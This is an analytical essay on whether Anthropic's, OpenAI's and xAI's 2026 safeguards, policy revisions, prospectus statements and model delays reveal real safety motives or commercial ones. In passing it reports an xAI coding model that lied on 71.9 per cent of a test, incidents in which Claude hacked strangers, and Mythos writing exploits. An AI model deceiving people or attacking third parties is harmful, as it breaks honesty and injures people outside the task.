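Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it blocked almost all biology questions at launch and passed them to an older model, Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they could not get elsewhere.

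The filter blocked a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. One observer complained that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Refusals like these also give customers, such as a drug company that can't use Fable 5 to design molecules, a reason to try a competitor's model. That reason is weaker if the competitor blocks the same work, and some other developers have added similar classifiers.

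In August Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the older model fell by about 85 per cent. People could now ask about their symptoms or a blood test, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development.

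This pattern fits a concern about weapons better than it fits customer demand. Anthropic loosened the filter where the danger was lowest, whereas a company trying mainly to recover lost sales would have been eager to readmit drug developers, who can spend far more than someone asking about a blood test. However, ordinary health questions are also by far the most common, so the change removed most of the complaints.

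Anthropic's policy explains why Fable 5 had a biology filter, but not why the filter was so wide. The version in force at the launch called for classifiers at least as robust as those of 2025, which blocked only a narrow class of material. According to the company's account of the launch, a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and a crude one let it release the model for everything except biology. Although the danger created the need for a filter, the wish to start selling the model seems to have determined what kind of filter Anthropic used.

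Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biologists. Vetted participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser biology safeguards and all other safeguards still in place. The October 2024 plan had already proposed judging applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work, so the idea predates the 2026 complaints. But the programme also wins back customers the filter had blocked, so its existence is a poor test of motive.

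Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and at first admitted only American organisations, although it is working with the government to admit foreign ones. The government's involvement probably explains the national limit. The policy doesn't explain it, because a vaccine laboratory in Denmark is no more likely to make a weapon than one in Boston, and neither does customer demand.

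### Whether the rule bends

A developer that follows its framework when doing so requires little sacrifice may not follow it when the sacrifice is large. For Anthropic, the most demanding part of the old policy was the set of thresholds above ASL-3, which staff generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar to a pause. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years.

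Declaring that a model had crossed one of them could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he felt it and wanted it removed.

Such pressure makes a finding of "not crossed" less reliable. In an invented example, half of all borderline models have crossed a threshold, and testers never report a crossing by mistake. If they miss 10 per cent of real crossings, a model found "not crossed" still has a 9 per cent chance of having crossed. If pressure makes them miss half, that chance rises to one in three. A company's announcement that a model is below an expensive threshold is therefore much weaker evidence than an announcement that it has crossed one.

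On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the associated risks, as it had promised.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For the more dangerous capabilities, it recommends strong measures to the industry but declines to commit to them alone. The policy also requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which are not firm commitments.

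The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits Anthropic to delay if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic can't match their safety. Neither commitment applies if even one careless rival is close behind.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

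- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so a pause by one company was unlikely to lead to rules for all.
- Some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. A report by the research institute RAND had found the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

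Anthropic argues that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. Karnofsky adds that METR's original 2023 proposal included an escape clause for exactly this situation, and that it was better to revise the policy openly in advance than at the last moment.

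Critics object mainly to the broken expectation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

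Anthropic's arguments may well be right. A pause that left less careful companies in front might have made the world more dangerous, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a threshold had been crossed, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. But whether the revision was wise is a separate question from whether the old policy constrained the company. Anthropic kept the requirement it could meet at moderate cost and withdrew the one that might have stopped its business. This is good evidence that the policy could get a classifier built, but weak evidence that it could ever have forced a long pause. Karnofsky himself doubts that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

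On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic made another revision, rewriting its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier version applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The new one applies to a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such work would otherwise need, which sounds harder to reach. But it also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old version required far greater damage, and this makes it easier to reach. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

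An outsider can't tell whether Fable 5 would have crossed the old threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had little reason to avoid crossing the threshold. The main consequence would have been extending ASL-3 protections to more kinds of biology, and Fable 5's filter already covered nearly all of biology.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, against a median of 18. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a record, so outsiders can at least see where it has retreated.

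The rule failed more plainly at xAI. In August 2025 the company adopted a policy against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. The result was above the threshold and should have stopped the release.

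### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI left itself some flexibility by saying that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released one.

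Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that competition, not safety, governs the company's decisions. OpenAI attached conditions when it announced the change: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

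A serious argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by blocking the same help and still annoys its legitimate users. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is less capable, more expensive or likely to be withdrawn soon. It also becomes circular if several companies rely on it, because each can cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards collectively.

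Anthropic's policy also refers to competitors, but as a reason to strengthen safeguards. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though this would not necessarily include a delay.

An analyst can use the OpenAI clause to test whether the framework determines how strict a safeguard is. If OpenAI loosened a safeguard shortly after a rival's release, while its own test results stayed the same, competition would better explain how strict the safeguard had been, though the framework might still explain why it existed. If OpenAI kept a costly safeguard after several rivals had released similar models without one, that would be strong evidence of the framework's pull, because the company would have passed up an exemption it had written for itself.

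### What OpenAI's two documents separate

OpenAI's two 2026 documents may help separate the effects of law from those of voluntary policy, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond them. A safeguard that appears only in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is probably a response to law, while one that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* probably is not.

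The important safeguards tend to fall under both a framework and a law. For biology, the middle tier in the legal document is almost word for word the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. A weapons filter on a model at that level satisfies both documents, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

Manipulation is a better test because the documents have differed on it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring. The 2026 legal document nevertheless includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the European rules cover. If law has a strong pull, OpenAI should have added safeguards against manipulation that it had previously thought unnecessary. But it calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may be the best way to address the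 risk, which is close to what it said in 2025. The law seems to have led OpenAI to include manipulation again, but there is little sign yet that it changed the safeguards.

Which department was responsible for a safeguard may provide further evidence. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the legal document and decides which updates it needs. If records showed that lawyers had proposed a safeguard that the safety staff thought pointless, legal pressure would be the likely cause. Unlike the safety framework, the legal document has no clause about rivals. If OpenAI used the framework's clause to loosen a safeguard, it would still have to keep any promises it had made in the legal document.

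Anthropic separates its documents in a similar way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She finds it troubling that only Anthropic's vague promises have legal force, not its detailed ones. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because the voluntary policy should concentrate on the risks the company considers most important, and because statutes define "catastrophic risk" in their own ways.

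One of Anthropic's most prominent safeguards blocks ordinary users of Fable 5.1 from developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw, but neither the company's voluntary policy nor its compliance document seems to require this. The policy's capability thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks by users. The compliance document places Mythos 5.1 in the lower category of cyber risk. The explanation must therefore be one of the other motives or a safety concern that Anthropic has not turned into a threshold.

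### How SB 53 joins the framework to the law

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear, and a vague promise will be hard to enforce. But once a safeguard is in the published framework, the company has a legal reason to keep it in addition to its voluntary commitment.

When a law penalizes a company for breaking its own safety framework, it no longer makes sense to ask how much of a safeguard is due to the law and how much to the framework. Suppose, in an invented example, that a filter costs $5 million a year. Keeping its word is worth $3 million to the company and pleasing customers is worth $1.5 million, so it would drop the filter. If it also expects a $1 million penalty for breaking its framework, the reasons add up to $5.5 million and it keeps the filter. There would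 be no penalty without the law, or without a framework to break, and in either case the company would drop the filter. Each is therefore a but-for cause of the filter, and the penalty's effect is due to both together.

The company can also avoid a commitment by rewriting its framework. SB 53 allows material changes as long as the company publishes and justifies them. The law therefore discourages a developer from quietly ignoring a promise much more than from openly withdrawing it. Had Anthropic's old voluntary policy been its legal framework, SB 53 would still have allowed the February 2026 revision, provided the company explained it.

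Enforcement can also affect what companies promise. A penalty, like the risk of a deception claim, gives lawyers a reason to prefer fewer and vaguer promises. This could explain why Anthropic's legally binding document is the thinner one. If a company's promises became vaguer when the law took effect, its safeguards didn't necessarily become weaker, since the company may be doing the same things while committing to less.

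Dates help a little in testing for a law's influence. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic could have dropped the Opus 4 classifiers in 2025 without being penalised under it. Since then, the law may be part of the reason a developer keeps a safeguard, even one it added for unrelated reasons.

### Comparing firms before and after a law

Economists often measure a law's effect with a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares firms the law covers with firms it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. For example, if a law required large developers to have a biological-weapons filter, the estimate would compare the change in the share of large developers that have one with the change among smaller developers.

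| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms with a filter | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Other firms with a filter | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 15 points |

Adoption rose by 40 points among firms covered by the law. It also rose by 25 points among firms with no legal duty, perhaps because filters became cheaper or models more dangerous. If the covered firms would have followed the same trend without the law, the law raised their adoption by 15 points, not 40.

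The estimate would be almost useless for AI safeguards because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas the Responsible Care study could compare thousands of chemical facilities. If there were five covered firms, the rise from 40 to 80 per cent would mean that adoption rose from two firms to four. If one of those firms had decided differently, adoption would have reached only 60 per cent and the estimated effect would be minus 5 points, making the law appear harmful instead of useful.

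The large companies that SB 53 covers also have more corporate customers than other firms, attract more reporters and are more attractive targets for lawsuits, so they might have adopted filters faster without any law.

Comparing places instead of firms doesn't help, because developers usually ship one product worldwide. If California's law led a company to add a filter for all its users, people in Texas would get it on the same day as people in California. Comparing the two states would show no effect, even though the law had caused the whole change. Early compliance causes a similar problem, because a firm that adds a filter before a pending law takes effect is counted as already having one.

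Copying between rivals is harder still to correct for. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. If uncovered firms copy filters that covered firms added because of a law, the law has affected the comparison group too. Suppose that 10 of the 25 points in the example came from such copying. Without the law, adoption would have risen by only 15 points, and the law's true effect on covered firms would be 25 points instead of 15. But some covered firms may also have added filters to copy each other rather than to obey the law, in which case even 15 points would be too high.

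## Weighing stated reasons and costly choices

Because there are so few developers to compare, an analyst also has to use what companies say about their motives and what they give up to act on them. Both kinds of evidence are easy to misread, because companies choose their words to suit their audience and an apparent sacrifice may be an investment.

### Who is listening

A company's explanation for a safeguard is most credible when lying would seriously harm the company or when the audience would prefer a different explanation. A launch announcement usually meets neither condition, because the public likes to hear that a developer put safety first, and a developer that exaggerates risks little beyond embarrassment and perhaps a legal claim for deception.

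Customers can check some of what a developer's sales staff tell them. A hospital soon finds out how often a filter blocks harmless questions, and its lawyers can write a promise into the contract. But sales staff talk about what the buyer cares about, so a pitch to a hospital that dwells on data security and never mentions biological weapons is mainly evidence of what hospitals want.

Companies have reason to avoid telling recruits the boldest lies, because recruits will soon see the company from the inside and can leave and talk. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. That is good evidence of what Coxon believed, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic adds safeguards, since colleagues who saw the same things stayed,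 although they also had shares to lose.

Companies have reason to be truthful in court, because witnesses who lie risk prison and the other side can demand internal documents. But their lawyers still choose which of the true reasons to mention. A company that accuses the government of punishing it for its opinions has reason to present a safeguard as a matter of principle. If an injured customer sued it for negligence, it might call the same safeguard normal industry practice.

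### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement or omission in such a document, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason not to make false claims in it.

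Anthropic had an equally strong reason to list every danger its lawyers could think of. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk that materialises, but rarely for mentioning one that doesn't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, against 15,600 in Meta's. When Anthropic writes that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", it is also making sure that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't told. The sentence is good evidence that the company is exposed to such a risk, but it does little to show that the risk led the company to install any particular filter.

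Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote so much about dangers to investors and so little about dangers to everyone else. This imbalance follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell investors how they could lose money. Harm to other people belongs in it only if that harm would also hurt the company.

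Selling to businesses is one way Anthropic could recover the cost of safeguards. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over a year. Usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. Customers without one can leave quickly if they stop trusting the model, so a reputation for safety is worth money to Anthropic.

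Customers can leave just as quickly if a safeguard gets in their way. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company discusses the trouble over Fable's data retention in its prospectus. The company also presents its public benefit structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Under that structure, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A director who approves an expensive safeguard therefore has a legal answer to shareholders who object. This makes caution easier, but a director could use the same answer to defend a safeguard that customers had demanded.

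Anthropic has told investors that its safety positions carry political risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company as saying that its public positions and advocacy "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, but says it expects to keep speaking out. That statement is more informative than most of the filing, because few investors want to hear that a company will keep antagonising the people who regulate it. However, a company might accept such a risk because it hoped to shape the rules in its own favour.

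*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would have to bear any uninsured loss, up to its value as a company, which *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) puts at $1.5 trillion. At that value, the earlier example's $1 billion safeguard against a $5 trillion catastrophe would save the company $0.75 billion on average, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

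A company's contracts can be better evidence of its motives than its warnings. According to Franzen, some of Anthropic's agreements with the outside evaluators who test its models expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. This risk is a small cost, but Anthropic accepted it to get its models tested.

### Calvin's nine criticisms

Ten days before the prospectus appeared, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

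*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft turned ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language, that its risk threshold came from California law, and that the company would revise parts of it. The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices rather than the public. But a draft law also reflects what its drafters think can pass, and Cimino pointed out that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained.

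Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, said on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Dario Amodei replied at length two days later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine criticisms and summarises the answers, which fall into three groups.

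| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip-design team, has made computing deals worth $500 billion, lets Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, and spends huge amounts of computing on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business, and it began before he called for a slower pace |
| It dropped its promises to slow or stop on its own, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models used inside the company | It needed the flexibility |
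| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | It could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

The criticisms add up to an argument that Calvin did not set out formally but that runs roughly like this:

1. A company that thinks AI dangerous enough to slow down should accept limits on its own speed.
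2. Anthropic has instead sped up and loosened its limits.
3. When it had a chance to shape federal law, it proposed weak limits there too.
4. Its statements about safety are therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

The second step is well documented, but the first is open to dispute, because a company could sincerely believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone more careless. Anthropic gave that reason in February for dropping its promises. It would have done most of what is on Calvin's list whether it sincerely believed this or cared only about winning. The draft bill is harder to excuse this way, since a federal law would also slow Anthropic's American rivals.

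Amodei's point about dates answers a charge of hypocrisy, because someone who signs computing deals in the spring and calls for a slower pace in September has not broken his word. It doesn't show whether the company will use those computers any more slowly.

### Amodei's nine decisions

Amodei answered with a list of his own, of decisions from the past year that he called "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits". By Mowshowitz's summary, they were:

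- helping to pass SB 53
- the strict biology classifiers
- holding back Mythos
- publishing a policy essay that called for regulation
- the clash with the Pentagon
- supporting limits on chip exports to China
- the ban on Chinese-controlled customers
- publishing long reports on models and their risks
- giving 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund.

The reasoning around the list has five steps:

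1. Anthropic's strategy is to raise standards across the industry by example, and the example is "hugely more effective" if it comes from a company at the frontier.
2. Much of what Calvin criticises follows from the need to stay there.
3. The nine decisions cost Anthropic a great deal and made AI safer.
4. They "far outweigh" Calvin's list.
5. Anyone can invent an ulterior motive for each decision, but most such motives are far-fetched.

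The fifth step is partly right. If an analyst rejects every good deed as soon as someone can imagine a selfish reason for it, no conduct can count in a company's favour. Alexander also gives evidence against the cruder suspicions, such as the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology, so he can't have been trying to raise a share price.

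But a belief held since 2013 doesn't establish why a particular filter exists in 2026. Other explanations, such as a shortage of chips, don't have to involve bad intent. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the nine was a "nefarious scheme", but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, left Anthropic with little choice.

The first two steps have the same weakness that Amodei finds in his critics. If staying at the frontier is itself part of the safety strategy, a chip team and $500 billion of computing count as safety measures, and so would almost any profitable investment. The claim can be tested only if Amodei says how much speed the strategy requires and how much would be too much. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the following month, that the approach works to some extent even for a company that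 isn't leading.

The claim of "far outweigh" is hard to assess because the two lists have no common unit and each man chose his own nine items. Anthropic could publish the same list of nine times it chose safety over profit whether the two had conflicted ten times that year or sixty. A fairer test would start with every such conflict, which only someone inside the company could count.

The rest of the argument depends on the remaining third step. The decisions were costly, and the cost is supposed to show what Anthropic cares about.

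### When a sacrifice reveals a motive

Economists call the study of this kind of inference signalling theory. In Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. The degree can signal ability, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn than others do.

A release delay can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay loses any developer 8 in sales. A cautious developer values preventing the harm that the delay avoids at 5, so its net loss is only 3. An indifferent developer puts no value on preventing that harm and bears the full 8. Customers, recruits and regulators can't see which kind of developer they are dealing with, but they reward one they believe to be cautious.

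| | Cautious developer | Indifferent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of a delay | 3 | 8 |
| If being believed cautious is worth 5 | Gains 2, so it delays | Would lose 3, so it releases |
| If being believed cautious is worth 10 | Gains 7, so it delays | Gains 2, so it delays too |

When the reward is 5, only the cautious developer delays, so observers can tell the two apart. When the reward is 10, both delay, and although the delay costs each developer as much in lost sales as before, it no longer shows which one is cautious. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a developer was cautious should still think so after seeing it delay.

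This assumes that observers keep giving full credit for a delay, which sensible observers would not do. If half of all developers were cautious and every developer delayed, a delay would indicate only a 50 per cent chance of caution and would earn 5. That is too little for the indifferent developers, so some of them would stop delaying. The share of indifferent developers who delay would settle at a quarter, because a delay would then indicate an 80 per cent chance of caution and would earn 8, exactly what it costs them. So a large reward weakens the signal but does not necessarily destroy it, provided the audience is sceptical.

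At a reward of 5, the cautious developer delays, but it would not if either its conscience or its reputation were not a factor. At a reward of 10, it would delay even if it stopped caring about the harm.

The value of each of Amodei's nine decisions as evidence therefore depends on how much of the loss a company indifferent to safety could have expected to recover. It could have expected to recover much of what it lost by supporting limits on chip exports, because they hold back Chinese competitors. SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a safety framework, which it already did, and placed the same duty on its rivals. Amodei says that supporting the bill was "politically perilous" and that Anthropic wanted a stronger one. If so, the political danger is the part of the loss that is useful evidence of Anthropic's motives.

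The biology classifiers are better evidence of concern for safety than the gift of stock. According to Constantin, Amodei says that rivals sometimes cite the classifiers in sales pitches against Anthropic. A company indifferent to safety would find it hard to profit from a safeguard that competitors advertise against. The gift was expensive, but it was not a safeguard, and an indifferent company might also have made one to improve its image shortly before selling shares.

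### The Race to the Top

Amodei himself explains Anthropic's influence on other companies in terms of rewards. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to make the rest of the industry adopt them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that people underestimate how strong it is.

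If Amodei is right, some of Anthropic's sacrifices cost less than they seem to. Suppose a practice loses $50 million in sales but attracts 20 researchers whom Anthropic would otherwise have had to pay $3 million more each. The practice then leaves Anthropic $10 million better off. Amodei can still argue that the nine decisions were costly overall, since a reward may cover only part of a loss or arrive years later. But a stronger case for the Race to the Top weakens the claim that its winner is giving something up.

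The theory also predicts that safeguards will gradually stop revealing motives. Once the reward for a safeguard exceeds its cost even for a company indifferent to safety, every company adopts it, so adoption no longer shows which ones care. The public would still benefit, because it needs the safeguard more than it needs to know why it exists. To infer motives, an analyst would have to look at who adopted a practice before it became popular, or at precautions that recruits and reporters can't see, such as security for model weights. An outside auditor could observe such work directly, but a company that expects the audit again has a reputational reason to do the work.

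### The share offering

Selling shares adds investors to the audience and puts much more money at stake. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the sale closed two days later with a total of 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of these, and the company received the rest of the proceeds, about $92 billion before fees. If a reputation for caution had raised the price by 1 per cent, Anthropic would have received about $0.9 billion more, and its total value would have been $15 billion higher.

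In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A leader has less to lose than its rivals from a slowdown that binds everybody, and may keep its lead longer. The call is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Slowing down alone would be strong evidence, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't do that. Anthropic did commit, without waiting for others, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

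It is unclear, though, whether investors pay more for caution. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic played down in its prospectus how willing it was to bear real costs for safety. Five days before the company published it, Amodei had told Calvin and several hundred thousand readers how large those costs were. Both accounts can be true, since Amodei was describing past decisions and the prospectus mostly covers future risks, but the difference in emphasis suggests that Anthropic did not expect sacrifice to appeal to shareholders.

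If shareholders do not value caution, a sacrifice that Anthropic made with its share offering in view is stronger evidence of conviction than the same sacrifice by a company with no shares to sell. If shareholders do value caution, perhaps because they expect it to prevent lawsuits, the sacrifice is weaker evidence. The date of a decision helps a little in judging whether the offering influenced it. Anthropic refused to give way to the Pentagon nine months before the sale, although companies plan such sales well ahead.

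### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then announced he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

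Anthropic stood to lose much more than federal contracts. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay buying, not buy at all, or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also had to pay for the litigation. It could have avoided most of this by agreeing to different terms of use.

None of the ordinary business explanations accounts well for the refusal. The customer wanted fewer limits. The limits mostly protect people who aren't paying for Claude, such as Americans under surveillance and people an autonomous weapon might kill, so the externality test counts against customer demand. Fraud was not at issue. Fear of lawsuits is also a poor explanation, because the government was asking only for lawful uses and would itself have been an obvious defendant. The safety framework doesn't explain the refusal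 any better, because its capability thresholds don't cover surveillance or a customer's weapons.

A commercial explanation would have to rely on reputation. Engineers who dislike military work might prefer to join a company that had stood up to the Pentagon, as the Race to the Top predicts. Foreign governments and privacy-minded businesses might trust the company more, and the press might cover it more favorably. These gains are plausible, but Anthropic has not published how many recruits or contracts it gained, so outsiders cannot compare them with the losses. The gains would also have to be large, because the same dispute was scaring other customers away.

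The strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic expected in February, not on what happened later. Suppose it stood to lose a $100 million contract and saw a 1 per cent chance of a wider ban costing $5 billion. The expected cost of refusing was then about $150 million, which a good year of recruiting might offset. If it put the chance of a ban at 20 per cent, the expected cost was more than $1 billion. A record of what its executives were told to expect would be better evidence of its motives than any later statement about principle.

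Anthropic also kept refusing once it knew about the ban and the designation. By then, however, giving in would also have hurt the company, by disappointing everyone who had admired the refusal and showing the US government that pressure works. Its continued refusal is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than a first refusal made with full knowledge of the consequences would have been.

Even so, conviction explains the episode more easily than profit does, and an analyst who saw Anthropic's motives as purely commercial should partly revise that view. It is less clear how far this applies to other safeguards, because the refusal concerned what one customer could do with models Anthropic was already selling. A company willing to lose government business over surveillance may still hold back a new model for a commercial reason, such as a shortage of chips.

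## Model delays of 2026 put to the tests

Anthropic held back a new model in April 2026. OpenAI slowed one in August and dropped another in September. In November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model and paused the general release of new ones. Both companies gave safety as the reason each time. Each delay needs separate verdicts on what explains its existence, timing, coverage and ending. A verdict is strong if the rival explanations fit the evidence badly, moderate if they fit it less well than the favored one, weak if they fit it nearly as well, and open if the evidence doesn't yet favor any explanation.

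### Mythos, March to June

A data leak in March revealed that Anthropic had built a model much more capable than those it was selling. On 7 April the company announced it as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave members of Project Glasswing access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could buy, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The company had filed confidentially for its share offering just over a week earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

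Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at hacking. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the company's test on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic said that before selling such a model widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to test these first on a less risky Opus model.

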